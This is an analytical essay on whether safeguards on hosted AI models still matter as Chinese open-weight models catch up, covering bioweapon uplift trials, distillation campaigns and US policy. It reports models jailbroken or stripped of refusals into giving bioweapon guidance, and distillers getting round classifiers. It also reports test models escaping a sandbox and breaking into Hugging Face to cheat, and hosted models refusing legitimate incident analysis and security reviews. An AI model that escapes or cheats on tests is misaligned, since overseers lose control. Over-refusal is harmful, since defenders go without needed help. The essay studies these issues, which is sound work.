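A model can score well on tests and still be little help to someone who doesn't know what to ask. How much this matters seemed rather different in two trials with people.

In a trial that Anthropic describes in its February 2026 risk report, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, while people who used Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%. Every participant still made at least one error serious enough to count as a critical failure.

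*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested laboratory work instead of written plans. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, who worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that represented the work of making a virus. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Staff assessing the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

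| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the task of growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, but so few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, but it is compatible with a moderate benefit or none.

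AI seems to have helped people get started. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often made mistakes on a task that needed exact details, and novices have trouble recognising such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

The trial included no Chinese models, but it is still a useful guide to them. Participants used the best closed models of mid-2025 with the classifiers off, and these roughly matched what good open-weight models offered in 2026. If the comparison holds, those open-weight models give novices modest help with laboratory work.

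A real attacker could do better than these participants by taking more than eight weeks or by using software built around the model. But the attacker would also face difficulties that the participants didn't, because the trial provided the laboratory and materials and let people do the tasks separately.

RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* disputes that practical experience is such a barrier, arguing that models can put much of the necessary know-how into words. It reports that three models from 2024, including Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, gave accurate guidance on a difficult laboratory procedure. That finding concerns the quality of the text, though, and most of the people in Hong's trial failed with newer models. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, argues that the need for laboratories, equipment and trained staff is still a barrier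 to misuse, but a weakening one.

### What it means when an open model answers

In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall reports that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers will keep comparable abilities from malicious people once models that have them are free to download. For biology, this would mean that a hosted model's refusal is pointless if an open-weight model will answer the same question.

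MacCarthy (2026) reports an example in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Andrew Yoon, director of research at the non-profit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed how to make a dangerous virus. He told the model that the aim was to start a global pandemic, and the model answered.

The model complied even though the user openly stated a plan for mass murder, which suggests that it had no working refusals left. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that such models are increasingly easy to get.

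Some Chinese models will discuss biological weapons even with their refusals in place. The security company Mindgard used a jailbreak to get Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm to explain how to make them, according to *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons* (Vallance, BBC, 2026). Moonshot, which develops Kimi, responded with an internal review.

As with the early tests of R1, compliance doesn't show that the answer was useful. MacCarthy doesn't name the model in CivAI's demonstration or report whether an expert checked its answer. TIME's account of an earlier CivAI demonstration, *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*, describes only what "appeared to be" detailed instructions. Non-specialists would struggle to tell a confident wrong answer from a right one, and CivAI could hardly publish the text for others to check.

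A demonstration also doesn't show what the same person could have done without the model. *Propaganda or Science* made this criticism of an earlier policy paper that called for a ban on powerful open models. Apart from Anthropic's unpublished data, the policy paper's evidence on biological weapons ultimately came from one experiment without a control group.

However, an open-weight model has an advantage over a hosted one when a user needs many answers. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of them over weeks or months. A jailbreak on a hosted model is of limited use for such a project if the provider fixes it after a few days. A user who runs an open-weight model on a private machine with its safeguards removed can keep asking for as long as the project lasts, limited only by the model's ability.

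### Which help hosted safeguards still withhold

Hosted safeguards seem to be stronger in biology than in hacking. Anthropic runs classifiers that screen biological requests and answers, and pays up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak that works across the whole subject. More than 100 hackers a month take part. As of February 2026, the company knew of no such jailbreak that had become publicly available since the system was introduced in May 2025, though it had learned of private ones, which took longer to fix than it had hoped. This is Anthropic's own account, but it suggests that the safeguards block most people, as the substitution argument assumes.

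Defenders of these safeguards argue that the strongest closed models are ahead of open-weight models in the most important laboratory skills, such as working out why an experiment failed. On this view, the safeguards block access to AI's most dangerous capabilities. The companies' risk thresholds help identify those capabilities.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5.1 model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, with some uncertainty. OpenAI's "High" threshold, as defined in 2025, is similar to CB-1.

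The substitution argument is fairly strong for known weapons. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability in biology in mid-2025, and open-weight models have had more than a year to catch up. If AI gives novices only modest help, as Hong's trial suggests, hosted safeguards at this level prevent little harm. If it gives them a lot of help, open-weight models probably now provide much of it. Either way, the safeguards mainly stop people who wouldn't switch to an open-weight model, and someone willing to spend months on a weapon is unlikely to give up after one refusal.

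A large lead for closed models in troubleshooting would weaken this conclusion, because novices who switched to open-weight models would lose important help. The evidence for such a lead is mostly indirect. Researchers could measure it by repeating Hong's trial with three groups: one with only the internet, one with the best open-weight model after refusal removal, and one with the best closed model without safeguards. The difference in success rates between the two AI groups would measure the help that hosted safeguards withhold. But if 5% succeeded in one group and 10% in the other, the trial would need about 430 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

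Hosted safeguards have more to protect in the case of new weapons. Anthropic decided that its June 2026 model, Mythos 5, fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but called this decision "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5, the public version of the same model, with almost all biology queries blocked. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passes riskier requests to the less capable Opus 4.8.

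The safeguard thus withholds the help that Mythos 5 could give beyond whatever else the user can get. A month later, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on most of the benchmarks that Moonshot published. If it also matched Opus 4.8 in biology, a blocked user could get about as much help from either model, but still less than from Mythos 5.

That protection may already be gone. In November 2026, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well as Mythos 5 in the British hacking tests. If it is also about as capable in biology, anyone with enough hardware can now get the help that worried Anthropic in June. The hacking tests can't show whether it is, and finding out would be expensive. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, points out that the decision depends heavily on evaluations carried out by people. Testers would need similarly scarce experts to rate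 Kimi on the same scale.

The groups that might develop new weapons are also the best able to run a very large model privately. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Hosted safeguards can delay such a programme's access to the newest abilities by roughly as long as open-weight models lag behind hosted ones, which has been months for the best Chinese models.

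## Do safeguards on hosted models also limit what open models can do?

Safeguards on hosted models may also limit what open models can do, but probably only for a few months. If a Chinese developer trains its model on Claude's answers, anything Claude refuses to answer is missing from the training data, and the new model may be worse at it. The substitution argument leaves out this effect because it assumes that an open-weight model's ability doesn't depend on how well companies guard their hosted models. There is good evidence that Chinese developers train on Western models' outputs, and that safeguards hindered at least one of them. There is much less evidence that this has made a finished model less capable.

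### How a refusal could leave a gap in another model

Distillation is an ordinary technique. DeepSeek used it openly to make the small versions of R1. The dispute is about developers who do it covertly with a competitor's model, against its terms of service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how they obtain the answers. With a safeguard in the way, the process would go roughly as follows:

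1. **Access.** Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developer goes through resellers that control large numbers of fake accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 at once.
2. **Bulk queries.** The developer sends tens of thousands of similar prompts about a skill it wants, such as data analysis. Each prompt looks harmless on its own.
3. **Blocked answers.** The hosted model (the "teacher") answers most of them. If a prompt asks for something like a working attack on a browser, a classifier may block it, or the provider may pass it to a weaker model.
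4. **Cleaning.** The developer throws out refusals and poor answers. If it kept the refusals, its own model would learn to refuse.
5. **Training.** The developer adjusts the new model (the "student") to make the teacher's answers more likely.

In the simplest form of the last step, the developer chooses the student's weights θ to minimise

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y | x),

where the sum covers every prompt x and answer y in the collected data. A blocked prompt adds nothing to the sum, so training never pushes the student directly towards a good answer to it. However, the same weights produce the student's answers on every subject, so training on permitted subjects can still improve its answers on blocked ones.

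Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, measured how much hazardous capability open models can gain from the answers of safeguarded models. They asked safeguarded frontier models about subjects close to hazardous chemistry, without requesting anything dangerous, and trained open models on the replies. The training closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry between the original open model and an unrestricted frontier model. For example, if the open model had scored 20 and the frontier model 70, the trained model would have scored 40. Training closed more of the gap when the frontier model was stronger or there was more data.

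The safeguards therefore let a good deal of capability through, but they may also have blocked some. The 40% figure alone isn't enough to tell how much they blocked, because a student trained on unrestricted answers would probably fall short of its teacher too.

### The evidence that Chinese developers distilled Western models

OpenAI began privately raising concerns about distillation shortly after R1's release, according to Taipei Times (2026). In February 2026 it sent a memo to a US House committee. The News quotes OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs from US models for distillation, and that accounts linked to them used third-party routers to hide their location. In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

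Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google attributed such attempts to companies and researchers around the world and did not name any Chinese developer.

Anthropic has published the most detail. In February 2026 it counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, by MiniMax (13 million), Moonshot (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accuses seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five:

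| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These totals overstate the amount of training data, since Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it already had. But DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to make the small versions of R1, so most of these campaigns were still large enough to be useful for training.

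Anthropic also found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and shown those customers Claude's answers. DeepSeek did this to selected customers who were using coding tools such as Claude Code. Someone who switched from Claude to DeepSeek could therefore still have been getting Claude's answers, subject to whatever safeguards applied to Claude.

The strongest claim comes from a joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), which calls distillation the "core" of six Chinese companies' development strategy. Its details need caution because it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, although GPT-5 came out seven months after R1.

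The developers have given few replies. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's memo. None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. China's Ministry of Commerce did respond to the accusations about Kimi K3. Its statement, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, said the accusations lacked any actual evidence and amounted to a double standard, because many US companies had distilled Chinese models.

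Distillation very probably happened, but how much of the models' ability came from it is unknown. Anthropic says it used request metadata to trace accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and that metadata also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. OpenAI reached similar conclusions about both companies. However, Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't check the account data.

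### Does distillation explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits?

Kimi K3 was close to the best closed models on general benchmarks in July 2026, but it never achieved full code execution on ExploitBench, while the leading US models did on about half the tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offered distillation as one explanation. Moonshot may have trained Kimi mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks, while Anthropic's classifiers blocked advanced hacking requests. The article adds that the British and American testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, so they measured abilities that someone distilling the models could hardly have reached.

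That last point shows only that the hacking answers would have been hard to copy. The explanation also requires that Moonshot wanted those answers, asked for them and failed to get them.

It is unclear which Claude model Moonshot copied. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the US government accused Moonshot of copying Fable. But Fable 5 came out in June and Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot would have had at most six weeks to do so. The Ministry of Commerce also pointed to the short interval between American and Chinese releases. In a ten-day period that Anthropic examined, the vast majority of the requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus, an older and less capable line of models. Kimi's weakness could therefore reflect what Opus couldn't do even without safeguards.

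There is no public evidence that Moonshot asked Claude for hacking answers. In February, Anthropic listed the skills that Moonshot had targeted, including coding, tool use, data analysis and computer vision, and hacking wasn't among them. If Moonshot never asked about hacking, the data it collected would contain no hacking answers even if Claude had no safeguards.

Moonshot's models were also uneven before Fable existed. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. Safeguards don't block mathematics, so something else must have held the model back there.

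The best evidence against the hypothesis comes from Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities. Irregular ran its own copy of Kimi K3's weights, so Moonshot can't have been forwarding the requests to Claude. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model did well on short tasks, including some in browser exploitation and memory corruption, which are close to what ExploitBench measures. It also completed a multi-stage attack scenario, which no open-weight model had done before in Irregular's tests, but none of the open-ended research tasks on real software. Irregular concluded that the remaining gap seemed to be less in basic security knowledge than in working reliably over long tasks.

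This doesn't rule the hypothesis out, because a model could also learn that reliability from records of long, successful attacks, which classifiers would block. But several other explanations fit the results at least as well:

| Explanation for Kimi K3's weakness | What one would expect to find if it were right |
|---|---|
| Safeguards blocked the answers | Students trained on unrestricted answers write much better exploits than students trained on safeguarded ones |
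| Moonshot didn't ask, or copied a weak teacher | Switching off the teacher's safeguards makes little difference |
| Too little reinforcement learning on security tasks | More practice closes the gap without any new answers from a hosted model |
| Token limits in testing | Kimi's scores rise faster than US models' scores when testers raise the limit |
| Deliberate filtering by Moonshot | A version of Kimi K3 trained without the filter does much better |
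| Flattering general benchmarks | Kimi also trails on new, unpublished tests of harmless work |

The reinforcement-learning explanation has the most support. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had much more reinforcement learning than Kimi K3, solved more than twice as many tasks in Moonshot's own exploit test, even though Moonshot had removed attack material from its training. But Moonshot could also have distilled more answers between the two models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

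Deliberate filtering had an effect of only about ten points on Kimi K3's successor, so it is a weak explanation unless Moonshot filtered K3 far more heavily. UK AISI and CAISI stopped each run on the simulated network at 100 million tokens, which could explain part of that result. They also ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model, and based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

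### A comparison that would separate the explanations

A Western developer could settle much of this with a controlled experiment. The developer would train two copies of the same open-weight model on answers from its best hosted model, one on answers given with the safeguards on and the other on answers to the same prompts with the safeguards off. The prompts would include hacking requests and ordinary programming. If the second copy wrote much better exploits but was no better at ordinary programming, the difference would be the effect of the safeguards. Repeating the experiment with only the kinds of prompts that distillers are known to send would show whether the effect matters in practice.

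Outsiders can make a rougher comparison, between Moonshot's models and ByteDance's. ByteDance reportedly banned its researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If its models are as weak at exploits, relative to their general ability, as Kimi K3 was, blocked answers are probably not the reason for the weakness. The comparison is rough because the companies also differ in staff, data and computing power.

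### What Z.ai did when Fable's safeguards got in the way

The most direct evidence that safeguards can hinder distillation concerns Z.ai. Anthropic reports that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai's researchers turned public collections of software flaws into hacking challenges and tried to collect Fable's solutions. Fable's safeguards degraded the results, and the researchers eventually switched to another US company's leading model, using Opus 4.6 mainly to grade its answers. Anthropic says the researchers chose these two models specifically because they judged the safeguards to be weaker.

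This flatters Anthropic's newest model at a competitor's expense, but Anthropic also admits that its own Opus 4.6 was an easier target.

The switch doesn't seem to have set Z.ai back much. KrASIA reports that Z.ai claims a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench for GLM-5.3. GLM-5.2, released in June, had scored 24% in the British and American test. Z.ai may have run the benchmark differently, but Fasano and colleagues cite a CAISI assessment that also ranks GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The gain could have come from the other company's answers, Z.ai's own training on the challenges, or both.

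By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 was level with Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws but about 24 points behind at building exploits. Safeguards that allow the search for flaws but block exploits could produce this gap, but it could also exist because building a working exploit is usually harder than finding a flaw.

### Why any gap is likely to be temporary

A developer can train a model to hack without using another model's answers. Reinforcement learning requires only a set of tasks and a program that checks whether an attack worked, and Z.ai built its tasks from public data. In biology, checking an answer can take weeks of laboratory work, so answers blocked by a hosted model's safeguards may be harder to replace.

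Distillation also transfers general ability. Anthropic found that distilling a frontier model can help the student model reach dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contain little on either subject. Kaunismaa and colleagues found the same in chemistry. The effect is probably stronger in hacking because it depends heavily on ordinary programming.

The 2026 releases suggest that the delay can be short. UK AISI had cautioned that its estimates of the lag could not predict whether open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's jump in hacking ability. Within about four months of Mythos Preview, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits. Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available and has seen no attempt to distil it, so Z.ai apparently reached this ability without training on Mythos Preview's outputs.

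### What a real effect would change

If safeguards do slow the development of open-weight models, they have a benefit that the substitution argument leaves out. Keeping an answer out of a competitor's training data affects everyone who later uses that competitor's model, not just the person whose request was blocked. That includes people who have never had an account with a Western provider. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in the British hacking tests about five months after Mythos 5 came out. If safeguards accounted for even one of those months, everyone waiting to misuse an open-weight model that capable would have had to wait a month longer.

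The argument could then be partly self-fulfilling. If a provider dropped its safeguards because open-weight models were nearly as good, it would give the developers of those models the answers they lacked, and the remaining gap would close sooner.

However, the benefit would depend on the least protected of the leading hosted models. Fable's safeguards held, and Z.ai went to another company. One provider's safeguards can lengthen the capability lag only if its model can do something that less guarded models can't, or if the other leading providers block the same requests.

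## How did Western developers and governments respond?

Western AI companies mostly did not act on the substitution argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserved the right to weaken their safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones. Neither appears to have done so because of a Chinese open-weight model, and Anthropic made its safeguards stricter while those models improved. The US government was less consistent. In 2026 it briefly restricted two American models because of a jailbreak, but it did not restrict open-weight models that had already been released.

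### Clauses about competitors' releases

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which abilities the company considers dangerous enough to need special safeguards. In hacking, for example, a model reaches the "High" level if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful software flaws. A section added in April 2025 covers competitors. If another developer releases a model at this level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own in that area, on three conditions:

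- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. The last condition is a weak limit when the competitor's model is open-weight, because almost any safeguard is more protective than refusals that users can remove. The condition about overall risk is much stricter. OpenAI can meet it only to the extent that the substitution argument is true, and it would need evidence about switching that nobody has published.

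By late 2026, a competitor had arguably released such a model. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits, and removing its refusals cost about $1,200. But OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any change, and in May 2026 it called the framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. Chinese models may still have had an influence. OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the risk from other companies' models whenever they judge whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI doesn't have to announce how much this counted.

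In May 2025, Anthropic's safety policy had a similar clause in a footnote. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own requirements, because it would be adding little to the total risk. It promised that if it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI, it didn't promise to remain more protective than the competitor.

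Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The July version (Anthropic, 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. In it, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", although R1, Kimi K2 and GLM-5.2 were all available by then.

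Anthropic's own plan includes keeping its classifiers for known biological and chemical weapons at least as strong as its first ones, regardless of what other developers do, even though the substitution argument is fairly strong for these weapons.

If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies a decision partly by pointing to other companies' models, it must publish a comparison with those models and explain how this affected its assessment. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, must both approve. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the company's August 2026 assessment, that the assessment covered both the total risk and the risk Anthropic adds. Anthropic rated the biological risk as low, so it had little need to argue that other models were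 just as dangerous.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its limits than to retain promises it wouldn't fulfil. But GovAI also warned that other companies could use Anthropic's rewrite of its policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

OpenAI and Anthropic both measure danger against a fixed point in the past. OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm would be "net new", meaning it wasn't possible with the tools of, for example, 2021. It says that Meta's safety framework partly informed its criteria. Anthropic compares a model with the best AI of 2023 to decide whether it meets the threshold for new biological weapons. An ability therefore still counts as dangerous after a Chinese model with the same ability is released, but the release can affect how strong the safeguards have to be. For instance, Anthropic's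 2025 policy required tests of whether attackers could get much more help from its models than from "other available tools", which would include open-weight models.

Anthropic's policy has a large gap on hacking, where open-weight models are known to be close substitutes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the same assessment, points out that hacking is not among the policy's four threat models and has no threshold. Anthropic could therefore loosen its safeguards against hacking without following any of the procedures for comparing itself with competitors.

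### Stricter safeguards after R1

Anthropic introduced stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse in May 2025, four months after R1's release. In June 2026, it split its most capable model into two versions. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on biology and hacking. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only organisations that Anthropic approves can use it.

Anthropic did not act on the substitution argument, which would have supported relaxing Fable's safeguards as open-weight models caught up. It released Fable 5.1 in September with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, although Kimi K3 had come out in between. At the end of November, less than four weeks after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new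 frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

These decisions suggest that Anthropic thinks its safeguards still prevent harm, but they are weak evidence that it is right. A company may also want strict safeguards to protect its reputation, avoid lawsuits or satisfy the government.

The government gave American companies a strong reason of this kind in June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department placed export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a reported jailbreak, according to Aspen Digital, a policy programme. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) reports that this forced Anthropic to take both models offline worldwide. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Also in June, the government got OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners until CAISI had tested it. An American company could now lose weeks of sales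 over a jailbreak, regardless of what Chinese models could do.

Anthropic's response was close to the substitution argument. After the restrictions ended, it described trying the same jailbreak on less capable commercial models. Aspen Digital reads this as Anthropic indirectly questioning whether the ban had been effective.

### The Hugging Face refusal

The best-documented harm to honest users comes from an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safeguards switched off. The models escaped the test environment, broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test, and were inside its systems for about two and a half days.

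Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) explains that the analysis involved sending real attack commands and malicious code to the AI companies. The companies' systems couldn't tell whether the sender was investigating an attack or carrying one out.

The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. AI agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstructed the order of the attack, listed the passwords and keys affected, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face said this took hours instead of days. Using its own hardware also let the company avoid sending stolen credentials or sensitive logs to another company.

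Hugging Face distributes open-weight models, so it has an interest in promoting them. Its account is still good evidence that the safeguards on hosted models blocked legitimate work in an emergency. It is weaker evidence that GLM-5.2 was better at the analysis, because the hosted models never did it.

The incident also illustrates why companies have safeguards. The models that broke in had theirs switched off, and anyone with the weights of an open model can do much the same to it. Uren expected open-weight models to be capable of this sort of hacking soon.

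Safeguards will block many honest requests whenever misuse is rare and honest requests look similar to malicious ones. If 100 out of every 100,000 security requests are malicious, a filter that blocks 90% of those and 5% of the honest ones would stop 90 malicious requests and 4,995 honest ones. About 98% of the requests it blocked would be honest. A stricter filter would catch a few more attackers but could block thousands more defenders. Biologists face a similar problem with Fable 5.

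### Did Kimi K3 fix bugs that US models refused to touch?

Developers have also reported that Kimi K3 will work on security problems that American models refuse. The evidence is anecdotal, and the main example is Andrew Ng's account of a security review of OpenWorker that American models would not complete.

Ng's account is first-hand and names the models, and Hugging Face's experience makes it more plausible. But the account concerns one team and one piece of software, and Ng campaigns for open models. A refusal can also depend on the wording of a request or on what the model has already read in the session. The case shows that American models sometimes refuse legitimate security work, but not how often they do.

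It also doesn't show that Kimi K3 is better at fixing bugs. Testing that would mean giving each model the same known flaws, repeating each request several times, and counting both the refusals and the repairs that worked. A model that never refuses could still produce worse repairs overall. The test should include Mythos as well as Fable, since Anthropic offers Mythos to security organisations to avoid this kind of refusal.

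### Trusted access and its limits

Trusted-access programmes are the companies' main answer to this problem. The provider checks a customer's identity and intended use, then switches off some safeguards for that customer. Anthropic described such a system in October 2024, before R1. OpenAI's framework lists "trust-based access" as one way to show that a release is safe. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Glasswing project and OpenAI's Daybreak were giving leading security firms and researchers access to advanced models to find flaws in widely used software.

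A provider can learn things from a customer's identity that it can't learn from the request, so trusted access can reduce the burden on honest users while keeping the safeguards for everyone else. This answers the complaint about that burden, but does nothing about misusers who switch to an open-weight model.

Vetted access also doesn't help everyone who needs it. A company under attack can't wait for a provider to vet it, so it needs approval in advance. But many companies won't think of applying until something goes wrong. Small firms and volunteers who maintain free software may find it harder to qualify than a large security company. Even an approved customer has to send its data to the provider, which Hugging Face avoided by running GLM-5.2 itself.

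Even when defenders have access to a model, the time it takes to fix flaws can hold them back. Aspen Digital reports that Glasswing's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects turned up about 23,000 possible flaws, of which 1,587 were confirmed as serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 of the serious ones to the software's maintainers, but they had fixed only 75 by 22 May 2026. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

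Unfiltered access is also hard to limit to the intended people. Two lapses at Anthropic show this, although neither was part of a programme for security firms. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had this access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even a novice who wanted to make a known weapon. Mowshowitz describes a second lapse, in which a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted use of Mythos Preview. Anthropic checked the records and considered the risk low.

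### American proposals to restrict Chinese models

US officials considered several ways to restrict Chinese models. Most would have affected American businesses more than misusers.

| Measure | Who proposed or considered it | Likely effect on misusers' alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use by US businesses | US officials, reportedly, in July 2026 | Almost none, because criminals would ignore it |
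| Security guarantees and liability for US companies that host Chinese models | Trump administration, 2025 | Fewer American hosts, but no effect on Chinese hosts or private copies |
| Adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, which restricts trade with foreign companies | Commerce Department | Possibly slower development of new models; released weights stay available |
| Ban in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure | Two House committee chairs, November 2026 | Almost none |
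| Tighter chip controls and action against distillation | Anthropic, among others | Slower development of new models |
| Mandatory tests before release, for open and closed models | Anthropic, among others | Fewer dangerous releases, if China takes part |

The hosting order would have had the most direct effect on the kind of misuse investigators have documented. The LAMEHUG malware used a Qwen model through Hugging Face, and a host liable for security breaches would have had more reason to watch for such requests. But most attackers could still have used DeepSeek's and Alibaba's own services.

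The government had not adopted any of these restrictions by early August. The White House completed its voluntary framework for testing frontier models that month. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, it explicitly exempts open models after their release. The framework relies on companies wanting good relations with the US government, and Chinese developers have little reason to take part. American closed models could therefore face a review that their Chinese open-weight competitors avoid.

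In a July statement, Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejected a ban on business use because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He was replying to accusations that Anthropic wanted open-weight models banned to protect its sales, and wrote that the company had never called for this. Uren cites a source close to the administration who said leading labs or their allies lobbied for such a ban every three to five months. The source did not name the labs, so both accounts could be true.

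Amodei's reasoning about misusers is sound, whatever his motive. A ban on business use would remove a cheap competitor but leave criminals' options unchanged. Chip controls and action against distillation would affect misusers only later, by slowing the development of the next Chinese models. Mandatory testing could prevent a dangerous release altogether. Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global, including China, and thought a shared interest in preventing biological attacks might make that possible.

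In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among its examples. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. Besides the ban in federal work, they recommended building up American open models.

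That last recommendation could give misusers more alternatives to hosted models. A downloadable American model is as useful to a misuser as an equally capable Chinese one, unless its developer does more to keep dangerous material out of the training data. The policy might make American companies less dependent on China but also make safeguards on hosted models easier to avoid.

Two bills introduced in Congress on 23 July would go further for the most powerful models. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow down or shut down their models, which they can't do to downloaded copies. If the requirement covered open-weight models, it could stop American companies from publishing their strongest ones, but it would have much less power over Chinese developers.

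### Do restrictions on American models push users to Chinese ones?

In an August 2026 letter, five Democratic senators warned that unpredictable restrictions on American models would give businesses an incentive to move to foreign models, including Chinese ones.

Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that companies choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt, though he agreed that the administration's unpredictability made matters worse. DoorDash, for example, planned to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and use Chinese models for routine analysis.

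The growing business use of Chinese models is poor evidence about what misusers do when safeguards block them. Most of these companies weren't refused anything. They switched because the open-weight model was good enough and cost less, and many would have switched even if American models had no safeguards.

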